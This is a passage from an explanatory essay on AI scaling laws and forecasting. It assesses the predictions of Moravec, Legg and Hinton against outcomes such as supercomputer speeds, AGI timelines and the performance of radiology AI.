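# Forecasters who were right about what drives AI progress and wrong about what would follow

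## What the scaling view says and what a forecast needs beyond it

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving models by training larger ones on more data with more computing power. During the 2010s a minority of researchers and investors correctly held that scaling would drive progress more than new theories of intelligence would. Many of them also predicted which abilities machines would gain, by what year, and how they would affect jobs, medicine, transport and politics, but a good number of those predictions failed.

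*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, argued that simple neural networks would keep growing more capable as they absorbed more data and compute. A follow-up in May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, forecast that for the next two years the technology giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and the giants hurried out their own chatbots more than a year before the forecast period ended. The forecast got the timing wrong, but this did not require any change to the account of what drives progress. Branwen has since called it "the most important wrong prediction" on the list of forecasts.

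### Compute, data and better methods

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, example by example, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right ones. A language model trains on text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The usual measure of its error is the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next.

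Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates training compute at about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text takes about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The paper also uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the same model takes about 6,800 petaflop/s-days. The second input is data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points.

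The third input is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from these methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, although its 95% confidence interval allows anything between 4.5 and 14.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that figure with estimates from image classification and from the price of running models. All three correspond to gains of roughly 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

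A smooth yearly rate may mislead, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer. The gains were far smaller at small scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute mattered most for the most advanced models. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. This strongly supports the scaling view that compute drives progress, although developers still differ by as much as 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability.

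More of these inputs lowers the error by letting the network learn rarer regularities in its data. A small network has room only for the most common ones, while a large network can also hold rare ones. Only a large dataset contains enough examples of the rare ones to learn from. Larger networks and datasets both require more compute, and better methods waste less of it.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a measured formula for how the error falls as an input grows. In its simplest form:

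loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor stands for the randomness in the data itself, which no model can predict away. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems. Their fit for mathematics works out at 0.14 + 0.15 × compute^(−0.17), with compute in petaflop/s-days. Putting numbers in gives:

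| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.290 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.241 | 79% |
| 100 | 0.068 | 0.208 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.186 | 83% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so the absolute gains shrink predictably. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argue that this predictability lowers the risk of investing in large models, which helps to explain why companies kept building them.

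Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu made the first broad measurement in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of data, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In all four domains the error fell as a power of the amount of data. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, well short of the 0.5 or 1 that theory had suggested, so researchers had to measure them case by case. Better network designs lowered the error but didn't make it fall faster as data grew. Two different designs for predicting words, for example, had almost the same exponent, about 0.066.

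Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, then measured how the loss of Transformer language models changed with parameters, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Their formula had no lower limit on the loss, but they noted that the trend had to flatten eventually and guessed, with great uncertainty, that it would do so at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days.

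They also drew practical advice from the fits, and it was wrong. Given ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times the data. Developers followed this advice, building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and performed better across a large range of tasks.

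The discrepancy arose because Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how strongly each step changes the parameters) for runs of every length, and because most of their models were small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Small-Scale Experiments* how sensitive small models are to training settings. They could not recover a usable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and got an accurate one only with 256. So the people who had measured the effect of scale most carefully still misjudged the balance between model size and training data, and the industry followed them for about two years.

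Scaling has since spread to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI raised the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. The paper's own experiments used more than 400,000 processor-hours. It fitted the results with an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, which suits a success rate because it cannot pass 100%. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-hour run closely matched the second half. But the ceiling depended on the training recipe, and greater numerical precision in the network's last layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

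The curve is also specific to the kind of problem in the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

### From lower loss to a task and a date

Loss is a model's prediction error averaged over all the data, but customers pay for useful work. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would lead to better performance on useful tasks. They drew a comparison with the economy, where smooth growth doesn't show which technologies produce it.

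Ganguli and colleagues gave the standard illustration. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, even though the loss had fallen smoothly throughout. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

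Part of the abruptness can come from how people score a task. Suppose success requires twenty correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds on about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds on 36%, and at 99% on 82%. Steady improvement on each step then looks like a sudden jump in success on the whole task. A forecaster who knew the number of steps and the error rate on each could in principle predict the jump, but for most real jobs nobody knows either.

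Performance can also be irregular in ways other than abrupt change. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Results on one test of common sense followed an irregular curve in one laboratory's set-up and a smooth curve in another's. This evidence comes from two research projects, and better measurement may remove some of the irregularity. The 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues relies on the finding that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal abilities, but it concedes that those abilities are often hard to know in advance. *The Scaling Hypothesis* had raised the same problem in 2020, asking "How do we predict what emerges when?"

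The formula relates loss to compute, not time, so a dated forecast also needs a growth rate for compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate, the loss in Kaplan's fit would fall about 11% a year for as long as the fit held, which gives a dated forecast, but only of loss.

### Inputs, capability, adoption and impact

A forecast of AI's effects on the world has to connect four quantities: inputs (the resources spent), capability (what models can do), adoption (how far people use them) and impact (what that use changes). *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, shows how much separate modeling this takes. One module turns investment into effective compute, a second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can perform, and a third turns automation into economic output. Each has its own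 equations and limits, but the model still leaves out the supply of data and assumes a fixed list of work tasks.

Each link needs an assumption that evidence about the previous one cannot supply:

- **Inputs to capability.** The forecaster assumes that a certain amount of compute and data is enough for a certain task. A scaling law gives the loss at that amount and leaves the threshold for the task open.
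- **Capability to adoption.** Someone has to release the system, and others have to trust it, pay for it and have legal permission to use it. Branwen's 2022 forecast broke at this link, by misjudging what companies would dare to release.
- **Adoption to impact.** People respond to the new tool. If it makes a service cheaper, customers may buy more of it (economists speak of a demand response), and employment in the trade can then rise where the forecast had it falling. *GATE* handles displaced workers by running two extreme cases, one in which they all move smoothly to other tasks and one in which they leave the labour force for good. No measurement of compute can settle which is nearer the truth.

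Someone who is 80% sure of each of the three links, and has no reason to think they are correlated, should be about 51% sure of the whole chain. Any doubt about whether the inputs will keep growing lowers that figure further.

The way a forecast fails helps to show which step in its reasoning was wrong. A timing error puts the right event in the wrong year. An order error has one ability arriving before another, such as driving before essay-writing, when the reverse happens. In a size error, the event happens but is much larger or smaller than forecast, and in a direction error, the quantity moves the opposite way. A timing error may leave most of the reasoning intact, since a single step that takes longer than expected is enough to cause it. A direction error usually means that the forecaster overlooked a force stronger than the one they considered. Some cases involve two kinds of error.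 Public access to the tech giants' models came earlier than Branwen forecast, which is a timing error, but the companies also raced when he expected them to hold back, which is a direction error.

### Which forecasts count as cases

Testing whether a correct view of what drives AI progress leads to correct predictions requires three things on record. The first is a dated statement that compute, data or both would drive progress, because many people remember afterwards having thought so. The second is a dated prediction of a consequence, specific enough to be false. The third is either an outcome that anyone can check or a deadline, more specific than "eventually", that has not yet passed.

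Cases that meet these conditions still cannot show how often such forecasters fail, because commentators keep returning to forecasts that went wrong, such as those about radiologists and driverless cars. Ten failures could come from twelve forecasts or from a thousand. The same distortion can occur within a single document. Quoting only the famous miss in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* would make Branwen look like a poor forecaster, but the long list it comes from also includes two good calls, that video generation would progress rapidly and that automated theorem proving might be a surprise.

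Cautious forecasts also leave fewer records, because a researcher who said in 2016 that the effects were hard to predict made no claim that journalists could quote or critics could check. And a collection limited to people who were right about scaling has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they did better or worse than the sceptics. Failed cases can show where a particular argument went wrong and whether the same step failed more than once. But estimating a failure rate requires a set of forecasts fixed before anyone knows the outcomes, as in expert surveys and forecasting contests.

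## Forecasts from the growth of computer hardware, up to 2012

Before anyone had measured a scaling law, forecasters who thought computing power drove AI progress had no formula for predicting capability from compute. Some used the human brain as a benchmark instead. They estimated how many operations a brain performs each second, then extended the trend in computer prices to predict the year in which an affordable machine would match it. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on whether a lack of brain-scale hardware is what keeps machines from being intelligent.

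### Moravec and the brain as a yardstick

Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, blamed the poor progress of AI largely on computers that were about a million times too slow. Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, reached this figure in two ways. He first estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. His second estimate was based on neurons. If 40 billion of them can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain handles 40 trillion bits per second, while the PDP-10 handled at most 10 million.

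Moravec based his date of 1986 on the price of electronic components, which had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall 100-fold over the next five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and then tenfold over the following five. In 1976, about $1,000 bought a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. In 1986, the same power would cost a million dollars, "putting human equivalence within reach."

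Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed within weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) warned that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. McCarthy also proposed a way to test whether speed was all that was missing. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a single image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. A patient researcher should therefore have been able to show a computer seeing slowly, but nobody could. Moravec had partly answered this in his paper by arguing that researchers need power to try out many methods and learn from the failures, and that they can't try many at two days per image. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase.

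In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina seems to detect edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of a thirtieth of it, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction and many other values would have seemed just as plausible.

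Moravec wrote that supercomputers would have the necessary power within a decade, but that nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He thought AI would have to wait until a computer costing about $1,000 was powerful enough, which he expected before 2030.

The forecast had moved a long way by then, as Moravec himself recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

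| Period | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | Around 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

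The predicted date slipped by some 44 years between the 1976 paper and the last of these estimates. The slip can be roughly broken down using Moravec's long-run rate, a 100-fold fall in price per decade. Raising the brain estimate a hundredfold added ten years, and requiring a $1,000 machine instead of a million-dollar one added fifteen. The 1976 paper had also assumed a 1,000-fold fall in prices over its decade, which accounts for five more. The other fourteen come from the starting price. The paper used bulk prices for chips and memory, but by Moravec's 1998 account a complete personal computer with about the power of a PDP-10 still cost $1,000 in 1990. The brain estimate looks like the weakest part of the argument, but it explains less than a quarter of the slip, and most of the rest came from assumptions about prices and about who would pay.

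Moravec showed something his colleagues had neglected, that the computers available to AI programs stayed at around one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. When that figure began to double every year, machines started to read text, transcribe speech and follow roads. This supports the claim that more computing power helps, but it doesn't show that 10^14 instructions per second is enough for human-level ability. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed in the mid-2000s, and nobody knew what program to run on them. Forecasters still used brain-based estimates after that, most elaborately in the Biological Anchors model of 2020.

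### Legg's forecast of December 2009

Shane Legg wrote the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* in December 2009, when he was a researcher at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year. The post reviewed his predictions, as he did each December. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years and expected the line to continue to about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, "even if things slow down a bit." He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% credible interval from 2018 to 2036.

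The mean falls after the mode because the distribution is lopsided. AGI could not arrive before the day of the forecast, but it could arrive decades after the most likely year, so the curve rises fairly steeply and then trails off slowly. The unlikely late years pull the average towards them without moving the peak. Legg noticed this when he first wrote his beliefs down systematically. He explained that his average was later because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, not because he had become more pessimistic.

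In 2011 he described the curve as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. If that bell curve has centre m and standard deviation s, then:

mode = e^(m − s²), median = e^m, mean = e^(m + s²/2)

Legg's mode and mean fall 15 and 18 years after the start of 2010. These values imply that s is about 0.35 and the median is about 17 years, so the cumulative probability reaches 50% around the beginning of 2027. The curve's 90% interval runs from about 2019 to 2040. Legg's stated interval ended four years earlier, so it made less allowance for long delays than the curve does.

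Legg's update of December 2011 kept the dates and added a nearer target, an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all learned rather than programmed in, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had trained separate systems for each of these abilities. The first good candidate for a proto-AGI was DeepMind's own Gato, a single network from 2022 that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. Gato had no hearing, but even if it counts, Legg's date was at least two years too early.

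### The hardware forecast against the record

Legg's chart used scores on LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of equations. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by the same benchmark, so it is the right test of his forecast. The leader in November 2009, Jaguar, ran at 1.76 × 10^15 FLOPS, so reaching 10^18 required nearly 570-fold growth. In November 2020, Japan's Fugaku led at 4.4 × 10^17, about 250 times faster than Jaguar. Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 10^18 in mid-2022. Legg's forecast was too high by a factor of about two and early by about a year and a half, which is a good result over ten years.

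The forecast for 2030 looks much less accurate. The top machine in November 2026, China's LineShine, runs at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The record was 1.742 × 10^18 in June 2025, according to TOP500, so it has been rising by about 18% a year. It would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year to reach Legg's 10^20 by the end of 2029, and at the present rate it would get there around 2050. All 500 machines on the list together reach only about a fifth of Legg's number, based on the total in a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

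Yet the computing power available for AI grew faster than Legg expected. 翁 cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the world has installed AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the reduced numerical precision used in AI training, so 100,000 of them could in theory reach 10^20. The company xAI opened a cluster of about that size in 2024. LINPACK requires higher precision, at which the same chips are many times slower, so the forecast was still wrong by Legg's own measure. The growth in AI chips does show, however, that the list had stopped tracking the hardware that mattered. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, which Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes to AI data centers absorbing new hardware. The Express Tribune (2026) reported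 that LineShine came only fourth on a benchmark closer to AI work.

In 1998 Moravec wrongly assumed that the biggest computers would still be used for physics and that AI would have to wait for cheap ones. Companies have instead spent billions of dollars on single AI clusters, because one trained model can serve millions of customers. Moravec had noted that robots could copy what a big factory computer had learned, but he did not consider how this would affect the computer's value.

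### What Legg thought the computing power was for

Legg concluded from his hardware chart that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" for whether AGI was possible. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More power would still help by giving them a better tool for the search and letting them use less efficient algorithms.

He looked for those algorithms in neuroscience and machine learning. He thought the brain was a sensible design for an AGI. Neuroscientists were already making good progress on how it learns from reward, and each hint from them narrowed the range of designs an engineer had to consider. The cortex was much harder, and he doubted that research on it would help AGI much for at least five years. For that part he looked to machine learning, particularly deep belief networks, in which each layer learns to model the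 patterns in the layer below. He guessed that within ten years these and related methods would yield "hierarchical temporal generative models" powerful enough to fill the role of cortex.

This is a rather good loose description of what came next. A Transformer language model is built in layers, works on sequences and generates its output, and OpenAI's GPT-2 appeared in 2019, within the ten years. But deep belief networks fell out of use, and the Transformer came from work on machine translation and drew little on studies of the cortex. The 2009 post also contains nothing about training on very large amounts of text.

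Legg was more clearly wrong that computing power had stopped being the obstacle. Chinchilla, the 2022 language model, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The same training would have taken almost 1,900 years on the fast 10^13 FLOPS desktop computer Legg mentioned in his post, and more than ten years on Jaguar at full speed. A machine at 10^18 FLOPS needs about a week. So even if Legg had had the finished algorithm in 2009, he could not have used it at that size. The hardware growth he forecast, which he had treated as a convenience, made the method practical.

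Legg's later account gives scale a bigger role. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg traced his forecast dates to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He reasoned that computing power and data would both grow exponentially, making algorithms that could exploit them increasingly valuable, so people would find such algorithms. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would begin to unlock AGI. This account matches events much better than the 2009 post. He may well have believed all of it in 2009, since a short yearly update need not repeat every premise, but the post is evidence only for the part about computing power. Legg also told Patel that language models fit his 2008 thesis, in which a very good sequence predictor gets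 a designer most of the way to a general agent. The thesis had also proposed filling in missing words as a test of intelligence.

### Shulman's objection

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote the first comment under the 2009 post. Without disputing the year 2025, he asked whether most people with ability and knowledge similar to Legg's would give similarly clustered dates. It seemed that they would not, and in that case Legg could not put 90% probability on an 18-year window without a good explanation of why the others had reached different conclusions.

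Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and took the exponential growth of computing seriously. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias." Shulman named a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who had strong expertise in both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90% figure. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, adding that Tenenbaum came from cognitive science, a field Legg thought unlikely to help AGI. When Shulman asked how much of that field he knew, Legg said he didn't know a lot and that the papers he had seen struck him as shaky and speculative.

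Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange, whatever happens by 2036. Suppose an equally informed colleague had put only 30% on Legg's window. Someone with no reason to trust either of them more would average the two and say 60%. To stay at 90%, Legg needed evidence that his colleague lacked or had misread. Instead, he defined the relevant experts in a way that nearly guaranteed they would agree with him. His definition required, among other things, a belief in exponential computing growth, which was also a main reason for expecting AGI early. His low opinion of cognitive science didn't help his case much either, because neuroscience, the field he preferred, contributed little to the models that later succeeded.

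Legg's estimates soon moved in Shulman's direction. In written answers to an interviewer in 2011, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. This left a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2050, whereas his 2009 interval, if it was symmetrical in probability, left only a 5% chance that it would arrive after 2036. Legg nevertheless described his prediction as unchanged in December 2011. His central dates were the same, but he had greatly changed the width of the range, which was the point Shulman had raised.

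### The estimate in 2026, and what one forecast can prove

On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). His estimate implies that the most likely year in his 2009 forecast passed without AGI, while the mean year of that forecast is still ahead.

It is hard to say whether the target has moved, because the 2009 post never defined it. In 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term and expected any real machine to be above it at some things and below it at others. By 2023 he had defined the target as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. To pass his test, a machine would have to perform a broad set of tasks, and a deliberate search would then have to find nothing that people can typically do and the machine can't.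 Minimal AGI is much the same idea under a new name. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that it covers the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and that human teams would get months and full access to the system to look for weak points. Full AGI adds exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

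So the standard has not obviously dropped since 2023, but a reader of the 2009 post could have taken it to mean either minimal or full AGI. If it meant minimal AGI, and that arrives at the end of 2027, the forecast looks excellent. If it meant full AGI, the date becomes 2030 to 2033, which is inside the forecast's 90% interval but several years after both its mode and its mean.

The 65% is also a newer forecast than it looks. In late 2023, the log-normal curve from 2009, adjusted for the years that had passed without AGI, would have given between 40% and 49% for arrival by 2028, depending on whether 2028 itself counts. Legg's 50% at the time was therefore close to his old view. In late November 2026, the curve adjusted in the same way gives only about 14% for arrival before 2028, so the rest of the 65% has to come from what Legg has seen of recent models. If AGI arrives in 2027, he will deserve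 credit for his judgement of those models at least as much as for his 2009 forecast.

If AGI does arrive in the 2020s, that would do little to show whether the forecasters who chose that decade were skilled or lucky. Many people have published dates for AGI, and with enough dates spread over a century, one will be close whenever it arrives. The forecasts for the 2020s were also not independent, since Legg took his premises from Kurzweil, and Kurzweil and Moravec both worked from the falling price of computing. Even for an independent forecaster, a single result is weak evidence. Suppose a skilled forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth nine times in ten, and an overconfident forecaster's contain it six times in ten. One hit favours skill by odds of only 3 to 2, while ten hits out of ten on unrelated questions would favour it by almost 58 to 1. A miss would be nearly as hard to interpret,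 as Legg anticipated when he imagined people telling him in 2029 that he had been wrong and replied, "Come on, I said 50% chance."

His smaller forecasts are more informative, because most of their dates have passed. He was nearly right about 10^18 FLOPS, somewhat early on the proto-AGI and roughly right about the kind of model that would emerge. He underestimated how much computing power that model would need, and he will probably miss 10^20 on the measure he chose. His record is better than Moravec's from 1976 and suggests skill in judging the pace of the field over about ten years, but it is weak evidence for an 18-year forecast of something he had not yet defined.

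## The 2016 forecast that radiologists would not be needed

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known forecast was narrower than Legg's and had a much nearer date. Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. His reason, quoted in The New Republic, was that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists." He allowed that it might take ten years, and said there were already plenty of radiologists.

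The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton predicted that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would read images better than radiologists by 2021, or perhaps 2026. Gans considers that prediction within Hinton's expertise. The advice also depended on hospitals being able to use the software in place of a doctor, and on the need for radiologists falling faster than the existing ones retired. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so stopping in 2016 would not have reduced the supply until about 2021.

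### Why the forecast seemed reasonable

In 2012 Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Their network learned which features to look for from over a million labelled pictures, while rival programs relied on features that engineers had designed. It ran on graphics processors, chips sold for video games. Hinton told Mitchell in the podcast series *Machine Learning* that he had realised early how well these chips suited neural networks.

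Medical scans are also images, and hospitals already stored them digitally with written reports that a program could extract labels from. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton expected deep learning to outperform doctors because it would have broader experience than any of them. This is a scaling argument. If error falls steadily as a network trains on more examples, as Hestness and colleagues measured a year later, a network trained on enough scans should eventually overtake a radiologist, who can read only a limited number in a career.

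Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Two other leading AI researchers, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and did not object. The Stanford radiologist Langlotz (2019) lists similar forecasts from 2016 in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* One, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was that machine learning would displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists. Another was that AI would replace radiologists before their executive assistants. Hinton gave the same estimate of five or ten years to Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, so he had not simply misspoken in Toronto.

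### From one finding to a whole scan

The prediction soon seemed to be coming true. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on about 99,000 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. They compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 new images. The images had no confirmed diagnoses, so they scored each reader by agreement with the others. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of a reader's pneumonia findings that another reader also made) with recall (the share of the other reader's pneumonia findings that the first reader also made). CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference, although one of the four scored 0.442.

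This was weaker evidence than the headline suggested. When precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 0.435 means that another reader would reject more than half of the network's pneumonia findings. The radiologists in the test also saw only frontal views, without the patient histories and side views they normally use, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a side view. The network's training was also not very broad. The whole collection held 112,120 X-rays. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a former night-shift doctor describes reading 150 to 200 studies per shift, a pace at which one person would read that many studies in 560 to 750 shifts.

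In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it at three hospital systems. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A network trained on images from two of the systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from the third.

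At Mount Sinai in New York, 34% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other training site, the National Institutes of Health. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by where they came from scored 0.861. Zech's team showed that a network could identify the hospital system from an image more than 99.9% of the time, so it could use the same shortcut. When they tested the pneumonia model within each system separately, it scored 0.805 and 0.733, no better than its 0.815 at the third site. The original 0.931 had therefore overstated its skill even at the sites where it was trained.

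How much performance drops on data from other hospitals depends on the task and the measure. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, but this is closer to the worst results than to the typical one. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could compare results inside and outside the original institution for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A Johns Hopkins team covered in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* found that over 80% of 86 algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse.

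A small average loss can still matter. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of CT and MRI scans and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03. But when one system for detecting neck fractures was tested on older patients, the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. That means 300 false alarms per thousand patients without a fracture, instead of 60, and somebody has to check each one.

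Most of the products also detected only one finding in one type of scan, whereas a radiologist has to notice whatever a scan shows. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the products. Langlotz cites a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and imaging observations, many of them too rare to supply thousands of training examples. The physician Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy* (2026), describes a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it had not been trained to check.

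General-purpose models, which handle images and text together, may remove that limit. Mousa expects models trained for many tasks to widen coverage. One reader argues in a comment on the article at Works in Progress that broad training should also help these models cope with unfamiliar hospitals, and that they can combine a scan with laboratory results and a patient's history. Another comment cites Microsoft's June 2025 announcement of a system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult published cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. That test measured diagnosis from case records, not the reading of a day's scans. The accuracy figures above come mostly from networks built for one task, so the general models of late 2026 could exceed them.

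Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on what "better than radiologists" meant. A network arguably beat the average radiologist on one finding at one institution within a year, but after nine years the products on sale were still far behind radiologists across everything they look for in a scan.

### Computer-aided mammography

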